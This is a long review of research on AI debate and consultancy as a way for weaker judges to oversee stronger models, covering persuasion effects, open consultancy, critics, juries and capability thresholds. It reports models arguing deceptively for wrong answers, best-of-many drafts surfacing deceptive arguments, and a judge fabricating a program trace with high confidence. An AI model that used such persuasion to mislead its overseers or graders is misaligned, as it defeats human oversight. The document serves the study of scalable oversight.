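In the extreme case, a judge ignores arguments entirely and approves an answer only if it matches its own. If each question has two possible answers and the judge's own answer is right 90% of the time, its false acceptance rate will be 10%. If its own answer is right only 60% of the time, the rate will be 40%. The persuasion effect is zero in both cases, so the two judges would score equally well on a test that measured only this effect.

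Kim and Khashabi avoid this problem by measuring separately how often a model abandons a right answer and how often it replaces a wrong answer with the right one. In the invented example below, three judges each start with 80 right verdicts out of 100, then receive an argument for the other answer to each question.

| Judge | Right verdicts abandoned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts at the end |
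|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 2 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 79 |
| Easily led | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 44 |
| Discerning | 8 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 86 |

The discerning judge abandons four times as many right verdicts as the stubborn one, but it ends with more right verdicts because good arguments also lead it to correct wrong ones. An experiment that uses only wrong answers, as Hwang and colleagues' did, would favour the stubborn judge, because openness to arguments for wrong answers can only hurt. The better choice of judge therefore depends partly on how often the writer is right.

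*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) also counts both kinds of error. It asks models whether a reply would change the view of the person who wrote a post, then measures how often they accept weak arguments and how often they reject effective ones. But an argument counts as effective if it changed the person's mind, even if it was wrong, so a judge could match human reactions perfectly and still approve bad arguments that persuade people.

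A model's resistance to persuasion is also a poor guide to whether it can spot another model's mistake. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used nine models and four kinds of bias, and had one model check another's reasoning before giving the final verdict. Kimi-K2.5 was the most resistant model on several of the biases when it worked alone, but it was weak at correcting Qwen2.5-72B's biased reasoning. GPT-4o was the best checker against appeals to authority, appeals to the majority and distractions, while GLM-5 was best against sycophancy.

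## Does hearing the other side help a judge that cannot see the source?

A writer defending a wrong answer can leave out whatever would expose it, and a judge that doesn't know the subject won't notice the omission. In a debate, a second model has a reason to point it out.

### Why refuting a lie might be easier than defending one

In the proposal by Irving and colleagues, debaters keep attacking each other's claims until the dispute turns on something simple enough for the judge to check. One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them. But the debater must also say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and the two numbers have to add up to 78,500, so at least one must be wrong. The opponent points to it, and the debater then has to split that half the same way.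 After about 20 rounds, the dispute is over whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can test. A debater who gave the right total would survive every challenge.

Irving and colleagues also put this in terms of complexity theory. A judge that can only check a finished proof can handle the problems in a class called NP. If the judge hears a long debate between perfect players, it can handle the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

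The result depends on perfect play. The judge hears only one of a vast number of possible lines of argument, and an opponent who challenges the wrong half of the primes fails to expose the lie. The debaters also need evidence they can't fake, so they can't usefully argue about a coin toss if nobody reveals the coin. In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues had two agents compete to convince an image classifier by choosing which pixels of a handwritten digit it would see. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

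### Experiments with people

Researchers tested debate in ordinary language using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The debaters read the story, but the judge doesn't, or gets only a short look at it. The judge then chooses between the right answer and a tempting wrong one.

The first results were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with each story. Some also got short excerpts chosen to support each answer, and some got the excerpts plus a written argument for each answer. The excerpts made workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

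The writers of those arguments hadn't seen each other's work, so perhaps the judges needed to see rebuttals. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same team added counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes. When judges had only a weak incentive to abstain, they were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. The differences weren't statistically significant. These judges could also look through the story themselves, so they needed a debater's help less.

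Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story, and recruited experienced debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, although the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges' accuracy did not differ between the two formats.

In 46% of the judges' mistakes in human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, while in 52% of their mistakes in human consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. This suggests that judges would make fewer mistakes of the first kind and more of the second as debaters and consultants became more skilled.

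### More persuasive debaters and more persuasive consultants

Khan and colleagues tested that prediction with models that included GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.1. Debates and consultancies ran for three rounds. A consultant could write 300 words per round and each debater 150, so the judge read about the same amount in both formats. A tool marked which quotations from the story were genuine.

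The researchers used two methods to make the models more persuasive without training them. In the first, which worked better, a model wrote up to 32 drafts of each argument, and GPT-4-Turbo picked the one most likely to convince a judge that hadn't read the story. In the second, another model wrote criticisms of the draft, GPT-4-Turbo picked the most helpful one, and the first model revised its argument.

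To measure persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 debaters, each a model combined with one of these methods or a mixture of them. Each debater argued for both right and wrong answers. The researchers then calculated Elo ratings, which come from chess:

expected win rate of debater 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁) ÷ 400))

Here E₁ and E₂ are the two debaters' ratings. A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64% of the time. The ratings depend only on whom the judge picks, so a developer could use them to improve debaters without an answer key.

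With GPT-4-Turbo choosing the best of 16 drafts, judges had the following accuracy:

| What the judge had | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92% | not tested |

Most importantly, the AI judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did. The debate result held with three different AI judges. Human judges were also less accurate when two weaker models debated, although they answered a different set of questions.

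More capable judges also gained more from debate. In debate, they were more accurate than weaker judges at every level of debater skill, but in consultancy they did hardly any better. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts raised accuracy by 4 percentage points in debate and slightly lowered it in consultancy. On these questions, then, using a more capable judge did little to protect against one-sided arguments.

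### Why persuasion helped the wrong consultant more

Khan and colleagues suggest that the cause is chat model training, which rewards honesty, so models start out good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones. Choosing among many drafts turns up deceptive arguments that a model would rarely produce in a single draft. Extra drafts therefore help a consultant with the wrong answer more than one with the right answer.

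A simpler reason may also be that the judge believes most consultants, whichever answer they defend. Half of the consultants defend the right answer, so accuracy in consultancy equals balanced accuracy, and a judge that believes every consultant scores 50%. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the AI judge used by Khan and colleagues believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If that applies to the consultants in the table, an accuracy of 54% means the judge approved about 94% of right answers and 86% of wrong ones.

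When approval is already this common, more persuasive writing narrows the gap between approval of right and wrong answers, even if it helps both equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge believes 80% of consultants with the right answer and 50% of those with the wrong one, for an accuracy of 65%. Better writing then triples the odds of belief for both, from 4 to 1 to 12 to 1 for right answers and from even odds to 3 to 1 for wrong ones. The judge now believes 92% of the consultants who are right and 75% of those who are wrong, and its accuracy drops to 59%.

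In a debate, the judge has to choose one side. If it weighs the same odds against each other, they favour the right answer by 4 to 1 both before and after the change, so its accuracy stays at 80%. Equal gains in persuasiveness would therefore explain falling accuracy in consultancy but not rising accuracy in debate. Accuracy in debate would rise only if the debater with the right answer gained more. This happened in the tournament, where the higher a debater's overall rating, the greater its advantage when it had the right answer.

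But the strongest predictor of a debater's rating was which model it was, and stronger debaters used more genuine quotations. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from capable models finding better evidence, not just from their being more persuasive.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a study led by Samuel Arnesen, used a judge trained to be less credulous and a Llama model trained to debate. According to Michael, debate was the only format in which stronger models made the judge significantly more accurate. Persuasive debaters can therefore help even when the judge isn't gullible, though the damage from persuasive consultants may be partly due to gullibility.

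### Tasks with and without a hidden text

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether these results extended beyond stories. They used nine tasks and four judges, ranging from the small Gemma-7B to Gemini Pro 1.5. Gemini Pro 1.5 also served as the debaters and the consultant. In three tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which covered maths, logic, science, general knowledge and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

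Judges that could not read the text did better with a debate than with consultancy or guessing unaided, except for Gemma-7B, which did no better with a debate than without one. Every judge did best when it could read the text itself.

Debate still beat consultancy when nothing was hidden from the judge, but consultancy is easy to beat, so it is more useful to compare debate with a judge that answers the question alone. On the text-only tasks, Gemma-7B did worse after hearing a debate, and so did Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself. GPT-3.5 did better (p = 0.037), and the result for Gemini Pro 1.0 was inconclusive. One modest positive result among four judges is weak evidence that debate helps. Debate had no clear effect on the image questions either.

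Khan and colleagues had found similar results in preliminary work. On nine of ten benchmarks, GPT-4 did worse judging debates between copies of itself than a single model did answering directly. GPT-4 debaters didn't help Claude 2, a weaker judge, either.

A judge that hasn't read the story risks little by hearing the other side, but one that could have solved the problem alone can be persuaded to give up the right answer. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic problems that Gemini Pro 1.5 had misjudged. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's case, but this didn't help because the judge couldn't follow the refutation.

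The debaters' persuasiveness also mattered less than in the study by Khan and colleagues. Judges were somewhat more accurate with higher-rated debaters when they couldn't see the source text, but the other text tasks showed no clear trend. Choosing the best of four drafts made little difference on any task. However, Kenton and colleagues didn't train their debaters to win. Later experiments, including *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), returned to problems with nothing hidden from the judge.

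### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Debate may look good partly because consultancy is a weak baseline. Unlike an ordinary AI assistant, the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. Roger (2024) argues in *Open consultancy* that researchers should compare debate with a consultant that picks its own side.

In Roger's proposal, the developer trains the consultant by letting it choose its answer and rewarding it for being convincing. If right answers are easier to argue for, even a consultant that would otherwise deceive has to choose them to earn the reward. After training, the developer takes the consultant's choice as the answer.

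This can beat debate when the judge is erratic. In a simple model from *Open consultancy*, the right answer is slightly more convincing on average, by ε above zero compared with ε below zero for the wrong one, but how convincing each argument turns out to be varies randomly with standard deviation σ. A debate compares one argument from each side, so

chance that debate picks the right answer = Φ(√2 × ε ÷ σ)

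where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. If ε is a tenth of σ, this is only 56%. A consultant that can't predict the random part does best by always choosing the right answer, so it is right every time. By the same logic, if wrong answers are more convincing on average, it learns to be wrong every time.

Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 debate study, replied that the truth is not guaranteed to be more convincing when the judge hears only one side. He said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either. In a debate, the judge would see both arguments and have to choose between them. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better for very capable models, but thought it unclear when this would start to matter.

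One of the researchers behind the consultancy experiments defended the even split in another reply, arguing that if a consultant is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by always agreeing, and we learn nothing about supervision. The researcher added that debaters could also choose their answers, so open consultancy should be compared with open debate.

To compare open consultancy with open debate, Kenton and colleagues went back to their transcripts and kept the cases in which the consultant, or one of the debaters, defended the answer it would have given by itself. That answer was right 88% of the time on the tasks with a hidden text, 84% on the other text tasks and 71% on the image questions. In open consultancy, judges mostly accepted the consultant's answer, whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also some more of the right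 ones.

So which format is better depends on how often the writer is right. When the writer is right 88% of the time, right answers outnumber wrong ones by about seven to one, so wrongly rejecting an extra 1% of the right answers lowers accuracy about as much as catching an extra 7% of the wrong ones raises it. This helps explain why open consultancy had higher overall accuracy on the tasks with a hidden text. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both formats, while weaker judges still did better with open consultancy.

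So Roger is right that forcing consultants to defend wrong answers makes debate's lead in overall accuracy look larger than it would be in ordinary use. But debate still had the lower false acceptance rate when the models chose their own answers. Kenton and colleagues consider this more important for training.

The experiment didn't test Roger's full proposal. In a comment on a summary posted by Kenton and colleagues, Roger noted that the consultants argued for what they already believed, so their poor performance when mistaken was no surprise. It is still unclear whether a consultant trained to be convincing would keep choosing the answers it believes. The same exchange led the team to look for bugs, and in July 2024 they published revised results, in which the main change was a higher reported accuracy for open consultancy.

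### Better judgement or better evidence?

Another objection is that debate gives the judge useful passages from the story without making it better at weighing arguments. Khan and colleagues found that an AI judge did better when it saw only the debaters' quotations than when it also saw their arguments. In a survey of their human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Parrish and colleagues had also found that, of the excerpts and arguments, only the excerpts helped.

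Adding rounds of debate did not reliably make judges more accurate, which it should also have done if rebuttal mattered. The AI judges in the study by Khan and colleagues did best after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became noticeably less accurate after that. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, and the judge in Arnesen's study did no better with two turns than with one.

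Consultants could quote the story too, though, and their judges still did much worse. A consultant with the wrong answer could choose passages that seemed to support it and avoid those that didn't. In consultancies, 74% of human judges' errors involved a failure to get key evidence out of the consultant. In debates, the most common problem was a poor choice of quotations by the debater with the right answer, which contributed to 67% of errors. An opponent helps by looking for passages the other side would rather hide, which protects against false acceptance even if the judge's reasoning is no better. An opponent played the same role in the pixel experiment by Irving and colleagues, which involved no arguments.

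Arnesen's study offers a rough way to separate the effect of hearing both sides from that of hearing them respond to each other. One of its comparisons was "double consultancy", in which the judge hears a consultant for each answer.

| Format | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

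On the easier questions, adding a second consultant accounted for nearly all of debate's advantage. On the harder ones, it accounted for a little over half, so debate may help there in ways beyond giving the judge a case for each side.

If debate works mainly by bringing out evidence, it should help much less when the judge can already see everything, as Kenton and colleagues found. It should also fail if debaters can invent their evidence. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without a way to check quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story, and a judge that hadn't read the real one couldn't tell.

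## Does hearing the other side help a judge that can see the whole problem?

Even when the judge can see the whole problem and the opponent has no hidden passage to reveal, the opponent can tell the judge where to look. If a long program has one faulty condition, the opponent can name an input that breaks the program, and the judge then only has to trace that input. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found little benefit from debate on tasks of this kind. In 2026 experiments with stronger models and a changed role for the opponent, some judges benefited a great deal.

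### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a May 2026 paper by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger writer and a weaker judge from the same developer. Three pairs worked on 976 competitive programming problems, where a program is correct if it passes hidden tests. The other two worked on 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a model infers a rule from a few example grids and must use it to get every cell of a new grid right. The judge saw the problem and the full answer but couldn't run the programs.

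A second copy of the writer's model served as critic. It read the answer, decided whether it agreed and gave its reasons. The writer and the critic then exchanged two rounds of speeches, and the judge decided whether the answer was right. The team compared this with open consultancy, which has no critic. Neither setup forced a model to defend an answer it thought was wrong, so Roger's objection to the earlier comparisons doesn't apply.

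The team scored the judges by macro-F1, which combines two scores:

- F1 for wrong answers = 2 × wrong answers rejected ÷ (2 × wrong answers rejected + all errors)
- F1 for right answers = 2 × right answers approved ÷ (2 × right answers approved + all errors)

Macro-F1 is the average of a judge's F1 score on right answers and its F1 score on wrong answers. A judge that approves everything has an F1 score of zero on wrong answers, however few there are. If 60.8% of the answers are right, that judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

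| Writer and critic | Judge | Task | Solved by writer | Solved by judge | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 13% | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 29% | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | 0.777 | 0.791 |
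| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | 0.741 | 0.739 |

Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points for three judges. It made no clear difference for the other two, though the experiment could have missed gains of up to 3 to 5 points.

Qwen3.5-35B's gain from debate depended partly on its instructions to distrust the writer's defence and construct its own check. With simpler instructions, it did better in consultancy, and the gain from debate shrank from 14 points to 7.3. The suspicious instructions seem to have encouraged it to report bugs that didn't exist. In one debate, it rejected a correct program, claiming that one line would overwrite the wrong item in a list, although the line just above prevents this.

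### What the critic did to false acceptances

Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers. For the three judges that benefited, wrong answers that the judge approved fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points as a share of all answers. Dividing by the share of answers that were wrong gives approximate false acceptance rates:

| Judge | Answer only | Writer argues | Writer and critic argue |
|---|---|---|---|
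| Gemini 3 Flash | not comparable | 49% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% | 70% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 64% | 61% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32% | 38% | 43% |

The critic cut false acceptances by between a third and slightly over half, and barely changed how many right answers the judges rejected. But for Opus 4.5 it mainly undid the harm done by the writer's arguments, which had a persuasion effect of about 30 points. After a full debate, Opus 4.5 still approved slightly more wrong grids than when it saw the grids alone (22 compared with 19). The debate did help it accept right grids. It rejected almost none of them after a debate, compared with about a third when it saw only the grids.

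Elasky and colleagues reviewed the puzzle transcripts and found that in at least 89% of false acceptances, the judge adopted the writer's rule and checked the answer against that rule instead of against the puzzle. In one case, Opus 4.6 produced a grid with 165 wrong cells and explained it as four copies of the input, some of them mirrored. The judge, Opus 4.5, checked the rows that the explanation covered, found that they matched, and approved the grid. One of the puzzle's own examples contradicts the explanation, but the judge never checked that example.

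In the debate on the same puzzle, the critic objected that the grid contained the input twice, then dropped the point. The judge returned to the objection, saw that the input appears only once in each example, and rejected the grid.

### When a critic is worth hearing

The team proposes two conditions for debate to help. The critic must tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does when the judge sees only the answer. The judge must also check the critic's claims, not just summarise them.

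In the large Qwen pair, the critic's verdicts had a macro-F1 of about 0.86, versus 0.66 for the judge alone. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the critic paired with Qwen3-4B was better by less than one point. In all five pairs, including the two where debate had no effect, the writer's model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so this more obvious measure did not predict which judges would benefit.

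To measure checking, the team had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and note whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the program on an input. The three judges that benefited did so in 78–100% of cases, with or without a critic. With a critic, the rate fell from 67–82% to 16–31% for gpt-oss-20B and from 61–67% to 25–53% for Qwen3-4B. Hearing a second opinion seems to have made these two judges do less checking of their own.

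The best example of this checking is a problem about trees, which in mathematics are points joined by branches. The program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a requested total. For a tree with three points, the smallest possible total is five, but the program also accepted three and four. On its own, Qwen3.5-35B traced the sample inputs, found nothing wrong and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the minimum total, Qwen3.5-35B derived the minimum itself, wrote a test that neither debater had used, and found the bug.

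In one case, gpt-oss-20B judged a program that printed 4 for an input of zero, when the right answer was 1. The critic named that input. The judge replied with a table in which the program had a special rule for zero and printed 1, but the program had no such rule. The judge approved the program and reported a confidence of 0.99.

Critics also made up objections to right answers, in 3% to 11% of the programming problems but less than 2% of the puzzles. The team's explanation is that a false trace of a program looks plausible to a judge that can't run the program, whereas the judge can test a false rule about a puzzle against several examples.

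Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the team presents the conditions as a hypothesis. In both pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge also checked less. Following such a critic wouldn't have helped, so the critic's weakness alone could explain both failures. An experiment to show that checking matters would need to pair a good critic with a judge that doesn't check.

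### Checking the critic or copying it

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) casts more doubt on the idea that judges were really checking. Qwen3.5-35B's recall (roughly the share of cases it got right) was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. The other two judges showed similar drops. Part of the drop is unsurprising, because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems. But the team now thinks much of debate's benefit probably comes from judges agreeing, without checking, with a critic that is better than they are.

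The May results fit this. Judges that benefited from debate scored within about 3 points of their critics, as they would if they were copying them. The high rates of checking don't rule out copying, because they came from an AI reviewer whose labels nobody had compared with a person's. A judge can also appear to check while tracing only the inputs that the writer or critic suggested, which the team found in 35% to 70% of false acceptances on code.

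If judges mostly copy the critic's verdict, a developer could get nearly the same result by using that verdict directly. The critic also came from the writer's own model, so both would miss any error that model can't detect. For this reason, a commenter on the June post suggested trying critics from other developers.

Another commenter, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that a critic free to agree is part of a more elaborate grader, not an adversary. On this view, the test that matters for overseeing capable AI is whether a judge can cope with a model trying to win. The team replied that it plans to train models under both kinds of debate. Kenton and colleagues have already used an adversarial critic in training.

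The second commenter also questioned macro-F1, which favours judges that approve about as many answers as they reject. If half the answers are right, a judge that approves 50% of them at random scores 0.50, while one that approves 90% at random scores about 0.40. Judges approve more answers in consultancy, so debate could score higher even if it didn't help judges tell right answers from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues calculated that this bias accounts for only about one of the 14 points that Qwen3.5-35B gained on code. When they recalculated the results as balanced accuracy, the three original gains were still 13 to 14 points.

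Rebuttals made almost no difference to the judges that benefited. These judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they saw the full debate or only the answer and the critic's opening statement. Replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't help much, so the benefit didn't come simply from having more to read. The debates were free-form, meaning the models could argue however they liked. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine the limits of this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

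### Mathematics, where the writer's argument did the damage

The June post also added olympiad-level maths problems, between 721 and 745 for each of three pairs. It reports that debate beat consultancy in five of the eight combinations of models and tasks, including two of the three in maths. The macro-F1 scores for maths lead to a less favourable conclusion once they include the judge that saw only the writer's solution:

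| Judge | Solution only | Writer argues | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

All three judges scored 7 to 11 points lower after the writer had argued for its solution. Elasky and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the arguments led judges to agree with wrong answers. Debate beat consultancy for gpt-oss-20B only because it reversed this drop, and the judge would have done equally well with no debate. Only Qwen3.5-35B scored higher after a debate than it had at the start. On code and puzzles, by contrast, the three judges that benefited scored 15 to 19 points higher after a debate than with the answer alone.

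The maths results are also harder to interpret. In May the team had left maths out because the answer key covers only the final number. In one pilot debate, the number was right but the solution depended on an unproved step. A judge that rejected the solution for this reason would have been marked wrong.

Faulty answer keys had already misled the team once. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, debate appeared to raise the judge's false acceptance rate from 30%, when it saw only the answer, to 90%. The team traced this to the benchmark and later found problems in 57% of its tasks. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both ends. For 1 to 10 January that means ten entries, but the test accepted only nine. Debaters wrote programs that followed the instructions, the judge approved them, and those approvals counted as errors.

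### A better judge in place of a critic

Elasky and colleagues also changed the judge while keeping everything else the same. They gave the programming debate transcripts that Qwen3.5-35B had judged to Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had written the programs and critiques.

| What the judge saw | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Program only | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| Program and writer's arguments | 0.692 | 0.805 |
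| Program and critic's opening | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

The larger judge was much better than the smaller one without a critic but almost no better with one, as one would expect if both judges were following the critic. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore fell from 14 points with the smaller judge to 3.3 with the larger one, and with simpler instructions it fell to 1.9, which could be chance. A critic and a more capable judge seem to catch the same errors. The smaller judge with a critic did slightly better than the larger judge alone, which is encouraging for anyone who has to grade a strong writer with a weaker model.

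### Judges who already have an opinion

A judge can work out the answers to questions about programs and puzzles, but on questions of fact it often starts with a belief that the opponent has to change. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a study led by Salman Rahman, tested debate and consultancy with people who held mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

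Consultancy did the most harm to people with mainstream views, who started out mostly right. When the consultant argued against their initial belief, their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. Consultancy also tended to make people more confident, whether or not they were right.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on less familiar subjects. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three turns, and the judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general subject. For example, some believed that supersonic airliners never existed, which made them more likely to accept a false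 statement about American policy towards such aircraft.

The study collected 507 human judgments over five experiments. In the main debate experiment, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. This is good evidence that people in the debate experiment changed their minds in the right direction, but weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy. Judging by the percentages, only about 92 people took part in the debate experiment and 80 in the consultancy one. The two groups ended nine points apart, which is not a statistically clear difference with groups this small. The debate group also started below 50%, so some of its rise may be random guesses moving back toward 50%.

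AI judges started from much higher accuracy, because they probably knew many of the facts already:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma-3-4B's decline were statistically significant. Gemma's accuracy fell from nearly three quarters to about chance. The other two small open models, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, also became less accurate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell about as much in consultancy (84.4% to 76.6%) as in debate, so the opposing argument did little to prevent the decline.

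Carro and colleagues also assigned AI judges true or false beliefs through their instructions. Debate raised accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o, but did not improve the other judges. It strengthened Claude Sonnet 4's assigned beliefs, with accuracy rising from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and falling from 13% to 8% when it was false. But the researchers had told judges both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to abandon it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may only have been following the first instruction.

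### Juries

Several judges might be harder to mislead than one. Carro and colleagues regrouped their human judges into juries and took a majority vote. The votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident judges counted for more, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. These are the largest gains in the study, partly because the juries' accuracy was low to begin with. Individual judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so a simple majority vote was only slightly more accurate than one judge. Letting people discuss the case after the debate made no difference.

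For AI judges, voting did not significantly improve accuracy, and seven judges did no better than three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to discuss their verdict and reach agreement, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the loss came from juries in which two of the three judges had started with a true belief. Those juries' verdicts were right 92.6% of the time before the discussion and 81.9% of the time after it.

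Judges in the minority usually gave way to the majority, whichever side was right, but not equally often. These are the shares of minority judges who changed their answer when the jury didn't have to agree:

| Jury | Minority judge was right | Minority judge was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
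| 7 judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Among copies of one model, judges who were right had reported slightly more confidence than judges who were wrong, but they gave in more often. Carro and colleagues suggest that the wrong arguments may have been more persuasive, which would count against the idea that lies are harder to defend than to refute. They also offer a more mundane explanation, that models hold an assigned false belief more firmly than a true one.

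Mixed juries showed the opposite pattern. With seven judges, discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The difference between mixed and identical juries was statistically clear only at that size. The judges in mixed juries differed in both model and invented personality, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of variety helped.

### Is there a floor?

The June post by Elasky and colleagues claims that debate helps only when the judge is above a certain level of capability. A floor of this kind is plausible, since a judge that can't follow a refutation gains nothing from hearing one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, build the idea into a general model of how skill at a task depends on general capability *g*:

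- below a threshold *g*₁, skill stays at its minimum
- between *g*₁ and *g*₂, skill = minimum + α × (*g* − *g*₁)
- above *g*₂, skill stays at its maximum

Here α is the rate at which skill increases with general capability. The model fits a simple counting game well. The weakest language models all play it badly, and the strongest all find the winning strategy.

For debate, Engels and colleagues measured general capability by Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from people's votes between models' answers. They tested models from Llama-3.2-3B, rated 1103, to a version of GPT-4o rated 1377. On TruthfulQA, higher-rated judges won more often, but higher-rated debaters were no better at misleading the judge. Results were similar on QuALITY and a set of logic problems. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, neither role improved with capability.

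If the same model argues both sides, equal gains in persuasiveness cancel out, so we would expect a flat line for the debaters even if more capable writers were more persuasive. The judges' improvement is also ambiguous, because a more capable judge already knows more of the answers to TruthfulQA, and Engels and colleagues didn't compare its verdicts with what it would have said without a debate. Twenty questions per dataset are also too few to locate a threshold.

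They also estimated how often oversight would succeed if weaker models supervised stronger ones in a chain, across a total gap of 400 rating points. Debate had the highest success rate of the four games they studied, at 51.7%, and its rate was lower for wider gaps.

Results from small models that could see the whole problem fairly consistently suggest that a judge needs some minimum capability to benefit from debate. Qwen3-4B did no better with debate on code and did worse in maths. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy on factual statements fell by about 25 percentage points, and the older Gemma-7B did worse after text debates in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues.

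Among more capable judges, capability doesn't reliably predict how much debate helps. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 13% of the puzzles but gained 14 points from debate, whereas gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of the programming problems and gained almost nothing. If a judge needs some minimum ability to benefit from debate, that ability isn't skill at the task. Recognising a good objection may take much less ability than solving the problem, as when a critic names the input that breaks a program.

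There also seems to be a limit to how capable a judge can be and still benefit, because a judge as good as the critic has little to learn from it. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap between debater and judge is neither too small nor too large. They think Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters to benefit, and the small open models too far below them. But GPT-5.2, a stronger model than Claude Sonnet 4, was the one that improved. People, who presumably knew least about the subjects, improved too. The judge's existing beliefs, and how readily it gives up correct ones, may matter as much as the size of the gap.

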